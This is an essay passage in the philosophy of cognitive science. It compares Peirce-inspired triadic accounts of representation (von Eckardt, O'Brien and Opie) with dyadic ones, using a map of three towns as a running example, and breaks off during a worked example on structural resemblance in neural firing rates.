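# Does a representation need an actual interpreter? Von Eckardt, O'Brien and Opie, and the internal states of neural networks

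## What is a representation, and why might it need an interpreter?

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. Words, photographs and maps are familiar examples, and most philosophers of cognitive science hold that some brain states are representations too. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same word for the internal states of neural networks. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* that a book can be about Paris, but Paris is not about anything. Philosophers disagree over what makes the difference, including whether the book is about Paris by itself or only through its effect on someone who reads it.

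A paper map shows three towns, Aldham, Brook and Carse, as three dots in a row, with 8 centimetres between the first and second dots and 4 centimetres between the second and third. The towns lie along a straight road, 8 kilometres and 4 kilometres apart. The *vehicle* is the physical thing that does the representing, here the sheet with its ink. The *represented object* is what the vehicle is about, here the three towns and the distances between them. In other cases it may be a single thing, a property, an event or a state of affairs. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about its object, and it can be false. If the printer sets the middle dot 2 centimetres too far along, the sheet is still a map of the same three towns, but it gives the wrong distances. An *interpretation* is the effect the vehicle has on an interpreter, and this effect relates the interpreter to the object. For example,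 a driver in Aldham looks at the correctly printed map, thinks that Brook is 8 kilometres away, and decides to have lunch there.

Very different vehicles can have the same content. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, points out that the English word "tree" refers to the same things as the German and Indonesian words for tree, though the three words look nothing alike. So you can't tell what a word means from its form alone. Something must connect the vehicle to what it is about, and the two main families of theory differ over how many things that connection involves.

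On a *dyadic* account, representation involves only two things, the vehicle and the object. The dissertation *Whither Internal Representations?* defends a plain version, on which all it takes to be a representation is to bear a "stands-for" relation to something else. The definition doesn't mention the driver. She benefits from the map, but it was about the three towns before she picked it up. Anyone who defends such an account has to explain what makes the ink stand for the towns, and how it can still stand for them when the printer has put a dot in the wrong place.

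A *triadic* account adds a third element, the interpretation. Barbara von Eckardt, and later Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, defend such accounts, which go back to the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). A triadic theorist still has to say what connects the ink with the towns. She must also explain how that connection enables the ink to make somebody think of the towns, since otherwise the connection would not help make the ink a representation. And she must say what an interpretation is, which is much easier for a map than for a thought.

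The difference is easy to overstate. Simms notes that one can intelligibly call content a property of the vehicle even if the vehicle has it only because of its relations to other things. Similarly, a banknote's value belongs to the note, but the note would have no value without people who accept it. A triadic theorist can therefore agree that the map has content, since her claim is about what it takes for the map to have it.

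### Peirce's three-way relation

Peirce usually called a vehicle a "sign", and he defined the term dozens of times. In his best-known definition, from about 1897, a sign is "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity" (*Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, 1994). It "creates in the mind of that person an equivalent sign", or perhaps a more developed one, and Peirce called this second sign the *interpretant* of the first. The interpretant is an effect of the sign rather than a person. The driver is the interpreter of the map, and her thought that Brook is 8 kilometres away is the interpretant. Peirce later distinguished several kinds of interpretant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* describes the interpretant as our understanding of how the sign relates to its object, and treats it as the most distinctive part of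 his theory.

For Peirce, a sign also stands for its object "in some respect". A molehill on a lawn, to use the encyclopedia's example, is a sign of moles because moles make molehills. Its colour and size, which vary with the soil and the mole, have little to do with that. Peirce called this respect the *ground* and described it, rather obscurely, as "a sort of idea". In plainer terms, the ground is the relation between vehicle and object that an interpretation relies on. Peirce sorted signs partly by this relation. A portrait relies on likeness, a weathercock on a causal connection with the wind, and a word on a convention or habit.

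Peirce denied that a three-way relation of this sort is just three two-way relations, between sign and object, sign and interpreter, and interpreter and object. In a definition from about 1902, collected in Marty (1997), he wrote that the bond among the three members "does not consist in any complexus of dyadic relations".

The map illustrates what he had in mind. Suppose that it matches the layout of the towns, and that it slides off the dashboard and startles the driver, who happens to be thinking about the towns because she grew up in Brook. Each pair is then linked, since the map resembles the towns, the map affects the driver, and the driver thinks about the towns. But she is not reading the map. For her to be reading it, the map would have to make her think about the towns *because of* how it matches them, and nobody can state that condition without mentioning the map, the towns and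 the driver together.

Peirce's stock example of a three-way relation was giving. In a draft for his Lowell Lectures, *MS 464-465* (1903), he compares "A gives B to C" with a case in which A throws B away and B accidentally hits C. The accident is one two-way relation followed by another. Giving is different because it transfers a right of property, which can happen without the gift moving. Rights are a matter of law and so, for Peirce, of thought and meaning.

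The same draft sketches a proof. Peirce draws each relation as a spot with tails, one for every thing that the relation needs: one tail for a quality, two for a relation between two things. Joining two spots uses up a tail from each. Koshkin (2024), in *Is Peirce's reduction thesis gerrymandered?*, gives the modern form of the rule. If one relation has μ open places, another has ν, and one joins them at λ points, the number of places still open is

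κ = μ + ν − 2λ, where λ is at least 1.

If neither μ nor ν is greater than 2, κ cannot be greater than 2 either. Joining one-place and two-place relations in this way therefore never produces a three-place relation, however many one joins. But joining two three-place relations at a single point leaves 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 places open. Peirce used this to break up "A sells C to B for the price D" into two three-place statements about the same transaction, "A makes this transaction with C" and "This transaction is a sale to B for D". So he thought that relations among four or more things reduce to relations among three, but that some relations among three reduce no further.

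Peirce himself drew a well-known way round the rule from the work of the mathematician Alfred Kempe. Instead of saying that A gives B to C, one can say that there is an act *x* such that A is the giver in *x*, B is the gift in *x*, and C is the receiver in *x*. This uses three two-place clauses and no explicit three-place relation. Peirce's mature reply was that the repeated *x* hides the three-way relation, because all three clauses have to concern the same act, and a point where three lines of identity meet is already a three-way connection. Critics answered that Peirce had merely picked rules of combination that make his thesis true, which is the gerrymandering of Koshkin's title. Koshkin responds by allowing any rules, provided that one counts every three-way identification, including those that ordinary logical notation conceals by repeating a letter. Koshkin argues that the mathematics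 supports Peirce when identifications are counted this way.

For a theory of representation, I think it fair to say, rather less hangs on this than Peirce hoped.

We can rewrite the driver's case in Kempe's way by introducing an act *x*, where the sheet is what someone reads in *x*, the towns are what *x* concerns, and the driver is the reader in *x*. This *x* is an act of interpretation. The rewriting breaks the relation into pairs only by adding the interpretation as a further item, so it doesn't help someone who wants to make do with vehicle and object alone. But the proof cannot show that representation is a three-way relation. Peirce calls it obvious in his draft that meaning is one, and a dyadic theorist will deny this, so the case for an interpreter needs a separate reason.

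### Why correlation and resemblance fall short

The usual reason is that the relations available to a dyadic account are far too common. Many things vary together without one representing the other. The puddles in a yard grow and shrink with the rainfall, but few people would call a puddle a representation of the rain. Resemblance is even more common. Three pits in a pavement may happen to lie in a row with gaps in the ratio of two to one. They match the towns as well as the dots on the map do, but nobody takes the pavement to represent Aldham, Brook and Carse. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so the towns resemble the map as much as it resembles them. Two copies of the map resemble each other more closely than either resembles any town, yet neither is a map of the other.

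Peirce built use into his definitions. He wrote that anything can be an icon (his term for a sign that works by likeness) of anything else, so far as it is like that thing and "used as a sign of it". He treated causal connection the same way in an 1873 passage that Marty reproduces. A weathercock must turn with the wind to be a sign of the wind's direction, but this connection only makes it fit to become a sign. The weathercock is "not actually a sign unless it is used as such".

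The possibility of error provides a second argument. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature because it reliably varies with the temperature. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reports that most theorists think reliable covariation is not enough for representation, partly because a representation must be able to misrepresent. Suppose the mercury sticks at 20 degrees in a freezing room, so that it no longer varies with the temperature. If representing were just covarying, the thermometer would no longer represent the temperature, and so could not misrepresent it. The reading counts as an error only if there is a standard it fails to meet. Theorists usually base that standard on the mercury's function, which is to carry information about the temperature, whether or not it succeeds. Bechtel argues that we can identify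 this function only by looking at whoever or whatever uses the information.

He therefore counts three components: what is represented, the representation, and the user, which uses the representation to act or think with regard to the thing represented. Ruth Millikan calls such a user a "consumer". Daniel Dennett made a similar point in the early 1980s, writing that physical items are "by themselves quite inert as information bearers" and bear information only when they have roles in larger systems. Neither formulation requires the user to be a person, and Bechtel counts a valve in a steam engine as a user.

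A user can also help to settle *what* a vehicle represents. In a 1959 study, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fired faster when small, blob-like shapes moved across their field. From this correlation alone, the cells could be detecting either bugs or small moving blobs. Bechtel prefers "bug detectors" because the frog responds to the firing in a way that suits catching bugs. Measuring only the cells and the shapes would not reveal that response.

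These arguments show that correlation alone and resemblance alone are not sufficient for representation, but a dyadic theorist can ask for a more demanding relation. The dots are on the sheet because a surveyor measured the distances between the towns, while the pits in the pavement have no such history. Perhaps a match with the right kind of origin is a representation, and the definition doesn't need to mention a reader. Bechtel would presumably reply that origins matter because they fix functions, and that functions depend on users. That is plausible for thermometers and frogs, but much of the disagreement between the theories is about whether it holds in every case.

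### Representation inside and outside the mind

So far the map's interpreter has been a person with thoughts, which is no problem for a map. Maps, sentences, photographs and thermometer readings are *non-mental* representations, meaning that their vehicles are not states of a mind. The driver's belief that Brook is 8 kilometres away is a *mental* representation, whose vehicle is presumably some state of her brain. *Whither Internal Representations?* draws a related distinction between representations that have content only because we interpret them and those that have it because they come from a mechanism whose designed or evolved function is to produce things with content. Even this dyadic definition allows interpretation to be a source of content in the first group.

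The harder task is explaining how the driver's belief comes to be about Brook. If we say that the map is about Brook because it makes her think of Brook, we explain one representation by another, which is acceptable as long as someone goes on to explain the second. But saying that her thought is about Brook because it makes her think of Brook explains nothing. Appealing to a further thought doesn't help, since that thought would need an interpretation too. In Peirce's early theory, every interpretant is itself a sign with its own interpretant, so the series never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce knew this and was not troubled by it.

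Most philosophers who want to fit the mind into the natural world impose the *naturalism requirement*, which says that an explanation of mental representation must not presuppose anything that already represents. Causation and resemblance can hold between a brain state and a town without anyone thinking about either, which is much of their appeal to dyadic theorists. But both relations are so common that dyadic theorists must explain why most instances of them aren't representations. Triadic theorists can say that the pits in the pavement represent nothing because nobody interprets them, but for mental representation they have to describe an interpretation that is not itself a thought about the object.

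It is easy to confuse the question of whether there must be an interpreter at all with the question of whether the interpreter must actually interpret. The pits, the stuck thermometer, the frog and Dennett's remark about roles in larger systems bear on the first question. To illustrate the second, suppose that someone printed the map of the three towns last night and nobody has unfolded it yet. Two people who are both convinced that a map needs readers may still disagree about whether this one already represents Aldham, Brook and Carse. One may think it does, because there are people who could read it, while the other may think it will represent them only when the first driver opens it.

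## How do von Eckardt, and O'Brien and Opie, define representation outside the mind?

In *What Is Cognitive Science?* (1993), von Eckardt describes the assumptions she thinks cognitive scientists share, including that thinking involves representations. She discusses representation in general in chapter 4, following Peirce, and then turns to mental representations in chapter 5. Jay Garfield's review, *Just What Is Cognitive Science Anyway?* (1999), criticizes her picture of the discipline, complaining that nearly half the book deals with representation while linguistics and neuroscience hardly appear. But he found her "Peircean account of intentionality" (intentionality means aboutness) persuasive.

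### The parts of von Eckardt's analysis

Gerard O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015), restates von Eckardt's analysis in slightly different words. She calls the three related items the "representation bearer", the "representational object" and the "interpretant". He calls them the representing vehicle, the represented object and the interpretation, which he thinks fits better with how philosophers write about mental representation. The change is harmless as long as "interpretation" is understood as an effect on somebody rather than an opinion about what, say, a map means. Peirce wrote the definition of a sign as something that "stands to somebody for something", though O'Brien quotes it from page 145 of von Eckardt's book.

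The vehicle is a physical thing, so it has properties apart from what it represents. Peirce's example in *On Representations* (1873) is the printed word "man", which consists of three letters with certain shapes. He called such properties *material qualities*, and held that we can reach a sign's meaning only through them. The map's material qualities include its weight, the colour of its ink and the 8-centimetre gap between the first two dots. A reader relies on the gap and ignores the weight, but the sheet alone doesn't determine that the gap is the property that matters.

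The object can be a relation as well as a thing, so the map can represent distances as well as towns. Because the term "object" is so broad, the ground and the interpretation have to narrow down what a given vehicle represents.

In a later handbook chapter, *The Representational Theory of Mind* (2012), von Eckardt credits Peirce with two broad kinds of ground, similarity and causation. O'Brien adds a third, convention, as Peirce did when he distinguished words from portraits and weathercocks. Von Eckardt probably leaves out convention because her chapter is about the mind. Following a convention takes thought, so convention can't be what first gives thoughts their objects. It can still be a ground outside the mind, where people use rules they have already learned, as the driver does when she reads the letters of "Brook" beside a dot.

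Similarity can take more than one form. A colour photograph of a red door is itself partly red, so it shares a property with the door. The dots on the map have no streets or people, but the pattern of distances between them matches the pattern of distances between the towns. The gap between Aldham and Brook is twice the gap between Brook and Carse, both on paper and on the ground. This is *structural resemblance*, in which the relations among the parts of the vehicle mirror the relations among the things represented. The vehicle can be made of almost any material, so three knots in a string, spaced in the same proportions, would work as well as three dots of ink.

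### Which effects on a reader count?

An unfolded map blocks a driver's view of the dashboard, annoys her with its rustling, and makes her think that Brook is 8 kilometres away. Von Eckardt observes (on page 157 of her book) that not every effect on a subject counts as an interpretation. According to O'Brien, she requires that the effect be cognitive and that it bring the subject into some appropriate relationship with the object that the vehicle represents. The thought about Brook is an interpretation of the map, but the annoyance isn't, because it has nothing to do with the towns.

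The ground connects the map with the towns, and the effect connects the map with the driver. Both connections can hold even if the driver never thinks of Aldham, Brook or Carse. Von Eckardt's constraint supplies the missing link by requiring that the effect also connect the driver with the towns, which are the map's object.

The definition depends on what makes a relationship "appropriate". O'Brien suggests that the subject thinks about the object. Peirce wrote in 1873 that an experience of a representation "affords us a knowledge" of the object, which suggests that the relationship is one of knowing. That requirement is too strong, because the misprinted map gives the driver a false belief about the distance to Brook and is still a map of the three towns. O'Brien's suggestion allows for this, since a thought can be about Brook and be wrong.

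Peirce also didn't limit interpretation to thought. According to *The Sense of Grammar*, his general theory covers everything that a feeling, an action or a thought can interpret. Suppose that the driver passes a road sign for a sharp bend and slows down while chatting to her passenger, but can't afterwards report any thought of the bend. Her action suits the bend, and von Eckardt's phrase is loose enough to include it, provided that it counts as cognitive. O'Brien's reading includes it only if the driver had a thought about the bend without noticing. She may well have had one, but that is a psychological claim that von Eckardt's phrase doesn't require.

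A single reading of a map has several kinds of effect, and *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* describes how Peirce sorted them in 1909. The *immediate* interpretant is the whole unanalysed effect that the sign first produces, perhaps the driver's sense of a sheet with dots and names on it. The *dynamical* interpretant is the direct effect the sign actually has on her, such as her thought that Brook is 8 kilometres away. The *final* interpretant is the effect the sign would have on any mind in a position to work it out fully. This might include the conclusion that Aldham and Carse are 12 kilometres apart, even if this driver never adds the two distances. The first impression of dots and names hardly relates her to the towns yet, so it would not be enough to meet von Eckardt's constraint.

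In O'Brien's paper, the vehicle produces the cognitive effect in the subject. Anne-Kathrin Koch, quoting his phrase about this effect in her commentary *How Mind Might Matter*, inserts the words "of the object", which suggests that the object causes it. The insertion has some support in Peirce. Albert Atkin, in *Peirce's Final Account of Signs and the Philosophy of Language*, cites a passage in which the object determines the sign and the sign determines an effect on a person, so that the object determines the effect "mediately". This works well for a molehill, since the mole makes the hill and the hill makes the gardener think of moles. It works less well for a planner's map of three towns that are never built. The planner's colleagues read the map and think about the proposed towns, but the towns can't cause those thoughts because they don't exist.

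But "determine" need not mean "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the mole's part as a condition of success, since the hill fails as a sign of a mole unless it shows that one is physically present. If we read Peirce this way, the vehicle is the cause and the object sets a standard that the vehicle has to meet. O'Brien's wording fits this reading better than Koch's insertion does.

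### O'Brien and Opie's version

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation*, adopt the three-part analysis for a theory of the mind. Their theory is structuralist because they favour structural resemblance as the ground for mental vehicles. They treat maps and photographs as a starting point. The fuller statement about representation outside the mind comes from O'Brien alone, in 2015.

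O'Brien arrives at this view by criticizing dyadic accounts, which make one part of the world be about another merely because some relation holds between the two. He calls this a mysterious sort of action at a distance. He says philosophers have nearly always tried to explain it with ideas from the study of language, above all the idea that words *refer* to things. Theories of truth in the tradition of the logician Alfred Tarski made reference the obvious model. But reference doesn't fit pictures, maps and sculptures well, and O'Brien doubts that calling aboutness "reference" has helped anyone understand it better. A thought that the vehicle causes in somebody is at least more tangible.

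O'Brien and Opie take from von Eckardt the claim that an interpretation is a cognitive effect that relates the subject to the object. They say it is natural to understand this as the subject's thinking about the object. They therefore define non-mental representation as a *process* in which a vehicle triggers one or more thoughts in a subject about a represented object.

O'Brien calls representation a process, although we ordinarily use the word for things such as maps. Peirce used the words as O'Brien does. In *MS 464-465 (1903)* he reserves "representation" for the operation of a sign, or its relation to the object for an interpreter, and calls the concrete thing a sign or *representamen*. On this usage, the map on the driver's lap is a vehicle, and representation is what happens when she reads it.

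O'Brien also describes non-mental representation as a *functional kind*, a category whose members are grouped by what they do, whatever they are made of. Corkscrews, for example, all remove corks, though some have levers and others have a plain wooden handle. Similarly, a map, a photograph and a spoken word have hardly any physical properties in common, but each can make somebody think about something else.

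Peirce, von Eckardt and O'Brien all include the ground as well as the effect on an interpreter. O'Brien's reason is that a theory has to explain not only that a vehicle triggers thoughts about its object but also how the relation between the two enables it to do so. In the case of the map, it has to explain how the match with the actual distances helps make people think of the three towns. Similarly, people who look at the *Mona Lisa* think of a dark-haired woman with a faint smile, partly because they recognise, consciously or not, a likeness between the painted surface and a woman of a certain appearance. Without that likeness, the painting would not affect them in that way.

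This is a good reason to study grounds, but it leaves their status unclear. The ground might be part of what representation is, so that a thought produced some other way doesn't count, or it might be just the usual explanation of how the thought is produced. O'Brien's one-sentence definition doesn't mention a ground, which suggests the second reading, but he insists that a complete account must include one, which suggests the first.

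The two readings give different answers in some cases. Suppose that the map smells of fresh ink, that the driver's father worked at a printer's in Brook, and that the smell makes her think of Brook before she looks at any of the dots. The map has triggered a thought about one of the towns it represents, but she hasn't read it, and a freshly printed menu would have had the same effect. Or suppose that a child makes a heap of soil on the lawn with a bucket, and the gardener sees it and thinks of moles. The heap represents moles if any thought about the object will do, but if the ground is essential and must be the causal link between moles and molehills, the gardener has mistaken the heap for a sign of moles. Requiring the ground seems to give the better description of both cases, so the ground ought to be in the definition.

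### A map, a photograph and a word

In ordinary cases the two accounts agree on what represents what. The photograph in the table is a black-and-white snapshot of the church in Brook, and the word is "cuello", Spanish for "neck".

| | Map | Photograph | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A sheet with three dots and three names | A sheet with patches of grey | The sound of "cuello" |
| Object | The three towns and the distances between them | The church | Necks |
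| Ground | Structural resemblance for the distances, convention for the names and the scale | Causation by way of light, together with a visible likeness | A convention among Spanish speakers |
| Interpretation | The driver's thought that Brook is 8 kilometres away | A viewer's thought that the church has a square tower | A hearer's thought of a neck |

On von Eckardt's account, each effect in the bottom row satisfies the constraint because it relates somebody to the object in that column. On O'Brien's account, each column describes a process that ends in a thought about the object.

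The map needs more than one ground, since the pits in the pavement match its dots as well as the towns do. The names determine, by convention, which towns the map is about, and the gaps between the dots show how far apart those towns are. Having both grounds also explains how the misprinted map can be wrong. After the printer has moved the middle dot, the names still pick out the same three towns, but the gaps no longer match the distances, so the map misrepresents Brook's position. If structural resemblance alone determined what the map was about, the misprinted sheet would be an accurate map of some other three places, if any fit.

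Resemblance and causation can differ as grounds for what a photograph represents. Suppose the snapshot shows Ann, and a visitor who sees it thinks of her identical twin, Beth. The snapshot resembles both sisters equally, but only Ann is causally linked to it, because the light that formed the image came from her. Most people would say that the visitor has misidentified the person in the photograph, and we can agree if the causal link decides what an ordinary photograph is of. O'Brien's sentence doesn't by itself imply that the visitor is mistaken. A vehicle has triggered a thought about Beth in a subject, so we need a further reason to deny that it represents Beth to this visitor.

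Casting can reverse this ranking of grounds. If a film director hires Ann to play Beth, a still from the film may represent Beth even though the light came from Ann. So no ranking holds for all photographs, and what people use the picture for seems to help decide which ground counts.

The word is simpler in one respect, because only convention connects "cuello" with necks. Someone who knows no Spanish may hear it and think of a cello. The sound has a cognitive effect on her, but that effect relates her to the wrong thing, through a likeness between sounds that Spanish speakers don't rely on. A learner is a harder case. *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* mentions a hearer in whom "cuello" triggers a disposition to associate it with the English word "neck". By about 1906, Peirce was willing to count a habit as an interpretant. But the learner may get no further than the English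 word, as people often do when they rush through a vocabulary test, and a link between two words is not yet a thought about necks. Von Eckardt could say that the link relates the learner to necks indirectly, since the learner knows that "neck" is a word for them. O'Brien would have to say that the learner hasn't interpreted "cuello" until she thinks about necks.

### The map that makes its reader think of lunch

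The constraint is meant to exclude irrelevant effects, so we can test it on an effect that is cognitive but plainly irrelevant. The driver unfolds the map and, before reading any of it, thinks of lunch, because she ate a good pie the last time she used it.

Her decision to have lunch in Brook came from a thought about Brook's distance, but here she has no thought about the towns at all. The effect relates her to lunch, which the map doesn't represent, so by von Eckardt's constraint it is not an interpretation of the map. It isn't one under O'Brien's definition either, because that requires a thought about the represented object.

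But both answers depend on the assumption that the map represents the towns. The constraint doesn't help us decide whether the map has also come to represent lunch, because the map has had a cognitive effect on the driver that relates her to lunch. To rule lunch out, we would already have to know that it isn't one of the map's objects. O'Brien's phrase "represented object" likewise excludes lunch only if something else has fixed what the object is.

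The obvious candidate is the ground. The map doesn't look like lunch, lunch didn't produce it, and no convention links them. She thinks of lunch only because of what happened to her last time. We can check this by changing the link while keeping the thought the same. If she thinks of lunch because of a small knife and fork beside the dot for Brook, she is reading a conventional symbol for a place to eat. If she thinks of the pie because it left a gravy stain on the corner of the sheet, she is treating the stain as a trace of the pie, just as the gardener treats a molehill as a trace of moles. Both are interpretations of something on the sheet, whereas merely remembering lunch is not.

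Writing a ground into O'Brien's definition does not seem to work in every case. Suppose that the map also shows a lake whose outline looks like a pie, and that the driver notices the likeness and thinks of pies. The outline is a vehicle, it bears a relation of a recognised kind to pies, and she thinks of pies *because* she recognises that relation. This satisfies the definition even with the ground included. Yet it seems wrong to say that the outline represents a pie, since it represents a lake and only reminds her of a pie.

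The symmetry of resemblance raises the same difficulty. In Nelson Goodman's 1969 example, a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't represent the painting. O'Brien answers that interpretation gives representation its direction, because the painting makes people think of the Duke, whereas the Duke doesn't normally make them think of the painting. But a visitor who has known the portrait since childhood and then meets the Duke may well think first of the portrait, because of the likeness, and the Duke still doesn't represent the painting.

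I suspect any reader of maps would say that nobody in these cases is *going by* the vehicle. The driver who reads the gap between two dots bases her belief about Brook on it, so a different gap would have given her a different belief. The outline of the lake makes her think of pies, but she learns nothing about pies from it. Peirce suggests a similar condition when he requires that people use a likeness as a sign. Von Eckardt's word "appropriate" is vague enough to include this condition, since she can say that having a thing pop into one's head is not an appropriate relationship to it. O'Brien's definition requires only that the vehicle trigger a thought, but he could say something similar if he required that the vehicle guide the thought.

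### Where the two accounts differ

Von Eckardt, and O'Brien and Opie, largely agree on how to define representation outside the mind. They hold that it involves a vehicle, an object and an effect on somebody that must concern the object. They explain this effect by a relation between the vehicle and the object. It follows that a vehicle represents its object *to* someone. For example, a map can represent three towns to a driver but not to the driver's dog.

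O'Brien's definition is stricter about when there is any representation, because it requires a process to take place, so a thought must actually occur. Von Eckardt's constraint concerns the kind of effect that counts, and leaves open whether the effect must already have happened. The Peircean background to her account doesn't settle this. Peirce wrote that a sign "creates" its interpretant, but he also described the final interpretant as an effect that the sign *would* have, and *The Sense of Grammar* takes him to require only that something be capable of correct interpretation. O'Brien accepts that his view conflicts with how people talk about words and paintings, and he proposes to say that these have the *capacity* to trigger thoughts. This is in some tension with his comparison to functional kinds, since a corkscrew is still a corkscrew when nobody is using it.

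He also requires the effect to be a thought, whereas von Eckardt requires only some appropriate relationship. For maps and photographs, this causes him few problems beyond the absent-minded driver at the bend and the learner who stops at the English word. But it means he can't apply the definition unchanged to thoughts themselves.

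## What does the interpreting when the representation is inside a mind?

O'Brien's definition suits maps because the people who read them can already think. But thoughts are representations too, and applying the definition to them leads to a regress. Three premises are enough to start it:

1. A vehicle represents Brook only if somebody interprets it as being about Brook.
2. Interpreting a vehicle as being about Brook means having a thought about Brook.
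3. A thought about Brook is itself a representation, so it has a vehicle of its own.

Let V₁ be the map. By the first two premises, V₁ represents Brook only if the driver has a thought about Brook. By the third, this thought has a vehicle V₂, presumably a state of her brain. But the first premise also applies to V₂, so V₂ represents Brook only if she has a further thought, with a vehicle V₃. In general, Vₙ represents Brook only if Vₙ₊₁ does.

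The driver's brain has only finitely many states, and she has limited time, but the series would fail even in an infinite brain. Each vehicle would be about Brook only if the next one was, and no vehicle in the series would meet that condition by itself. Similarly, a cheque is worthless if the account behind it holds only another cheque, however many accounts there are. If V₂ and V₃ interpreted each other instead, only two brain states would be needed, but this would still explain one representation by another, which the naturalism requirement forbids.

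Anyone who accepts that there are thoughts and wants to keep the first premise therefore has to give up the second, at least for mental vehicles, and accept that interpreting a thought is something other than having another thought.

### Habits, consequences and dispositions

Peirce eventually decided that the chain of interpretation can end in a habit. *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* quotes a passage from about 1906 in which he says that a habit "may be a sign in some other way", but not in the way that the sign it interprets is a sign. Suppose reading the map leaves the driver with a habit of turning left at the church. A neighbour might take her habit as a sign that she often eats in Brook, but the habit can guide her without anyone interpreting it.

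Von Eckardt devotes the eighth chapter of her book, "Significance", to this problem. She begins with Peirce's view, turns to the regress as it arises in cognitive science, and rejects one solution as inadequate before presenting cognitive science's own. Her solution is presumably a version of the obvious one for a discipline that treats thinking as computation, which is that the interpretation of a mental vehicle lies in its consequences for further processing and behaviour. For example, the driver's belief that Brook is 8 kilometres from Aldham combines with her belief that Carse is 4 kilometres further on, and she concludes that the whole road is 12 kilometres long. Each physical state in a computation produces the next, so we can describe the process without first deciding what any of the states is about. *Peirce y la ciencia congnitiva* argues that Peirce closely anticipated cognitive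 science's solution.

O'Brien reaches his version by following the map's effects one step further. The map triggers a thought about Brook, which changes the driver's *dispositions*, meaning what she would do in various circumstances. She will now look for the turning after 8 kilometres, and if her passenger asks how far it is, she will tell him. The thought can produce these dispositions directly, whereas the map needs a thought to produce them. O'Brien therefore counts the change in her dispositions towards Brook as the interpretation of the mental vehicle.

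This stops the regress only if we can describe the dispositions without mentioning further representations, and O'Brien says only that this is "presumably" possible. We can do it for a glass, which is disposed to break if someone drops it. The driver's dispositions are harder to describe this way, because whether she stops at Brook depends on whether she is hungry and whether she believes that the pub is open. Philosophers have long raised this difficulty against behaviourism, the view that having a belief is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. In her 2015 commentary *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, Koch suggests treating a disposition as a second-order property, the property of having some other property that would cause certain behaviour given the right stimulus. This other property can be a physical state of the brain, so we can include the driver's hunger and her belief about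 the pub as brain states, without saying what they are about.

But it is still hard to say what makes a disposition one *towards Brook*. We could list the movements the driver's brain would produce under various stimuli without mentioning Brook. If we moved her to another road with a similar turning after 8 kilometres, she would steer the same way and have lunch in a different village. So her brain alone doesn't make her dispositions concern Brook. Where she is, or how she acquired them, must also matter.

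The two solutions usually agree, since what goes on in the driver's head affects what she would say or do. But dispositions to behave may be too coarse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which instructs. A state that informs the driver that the turning is close and one that instructs her foot to brake may both make her slow down. They differ mainly in how they interact with her other states, since she could also use the information to tell her passenger to wake up. An account that counts all consequences for processing can describe this difference directly, while O'Brien would have to work it out from a much longer list of dispositions.

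### Why add resemblance?

Even if the interpretation of a mental vehicle is a change in dispositions, O'Brien and Opie think we still need the ground. In a passage that Koch quotes, they credit von Eckardt with dividing the three-way relation into two relations, one between vehicle and object and one between vehicle and interpretation, and conclude that a theory of mental representation needs a part for each. Koch remarks that there is a third pair, the interpretation and the object. Peirce would have objected that the pairs don't add up to the whole. O'Brien connects the two relations by requiring that the ground *explain* the interpretation, so the relation between a mental vehicle and Brook has to explain how the vehicle can dispose the driver to behave selectively towards Brook.

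Since following a convention takes thought, that leaves causation and resemblance. O'Brien compares them using a thermostat, an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. As the room cools, a strip of two metals in the thermostat bends until it completes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Dretske argued in 1988 that the strip represents the temperature because the manufacturer gave it a job based on what it indicates. O'Brien replies that the temperature causes changes in the strip, and that the degrees of bending also match the temperatures in order. He thinks this match explains why the furnace comes on at the right time. The furnace would still come on when it should if the bending matched the temperature by coincidence, but not if the air heated the strip without changing its shape.

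The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because when the strip keeps its shape, the temperature no longer causes any bending. A causal theorist who takes the bending as the vehicle therefore also loses the relation her theory relies on. The first comparison is better, and O'Brien supports it with a case from biology. Some bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them towards magnetic north and so down into deeper water, where there is less oxygen. Magnetic north doesn't cause the lack of oxygen, but the magnets still work because their direction corresponds to the direction of suitable water. However, O'Brien acknowledges that Dretske counts any covariation that isn't a coincidence as indication, and thinks this makes Dretske almost a resemblance theorist. This suggests that they disagree partly about labels.

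Von Eckardt might not accept the thermostat as an example. According to Simms, she expects representations to have features such as being true or false and combining with one another, and she regards states without such features as barely representations. Thermostat strips don't combine into anything like the driver's conclusion about the length of the road.

### What is a structural match?

Robert Cummins objected in 1989 that if mental representation depended on resemblance, a thought about a red ball would have to be red and round. O'Brien avoids this objection by requiring only a match in relations, like the one between the dots and the towns. He calls this *second-order* resemblance, as opposed to the *first-order* resemblance of a red photograph to a red door. Brain states can have second-order resemblance to a red ball without being red or round.

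To define it, let V be a set of vehicles with a set of relations R_V among them, and let O be a set of objects with a set of relations R_O. The first system resembles the second if there is a one-to-one mapping *f* from at least some of the vehicles to objects, and a one-to-one mapping *g* from at least some of the relations in R_V to relations in R_O, such that for every vehicle and relation included

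if R(v₁, …, vₖ), then g(R)(f(v₁), …, f(vₖ)).

In words, whenever one of these relations holds among the vehicles, the corresponding relation holds among the corresponding objects.

Suppose that a group of cells in the driver's brain tracks how far along the road she is. The cells fire 10 times a second at Aldham, and the rate rises by 2.5 with every kilometre, so they fire 30 times a second at Brook and 40 times at Carse.

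| Town | Position on the road | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aldham | 0 km | 10 per second |
| Brook | 8 km | 30 per second |
| Carse | 12 km | 40 per second |

Here *f* takes each rate to the position beside it, and *g* takes "is a higher rate than" to "is further along than". Since 30 is higher than 10, Brook should be further along than Aldham, and it is. The order also holds for the other two pairs. The gaps are proportional too, since the rates differ by 20 and then 10, and the towns are 8 and then 4 kilometres apart.

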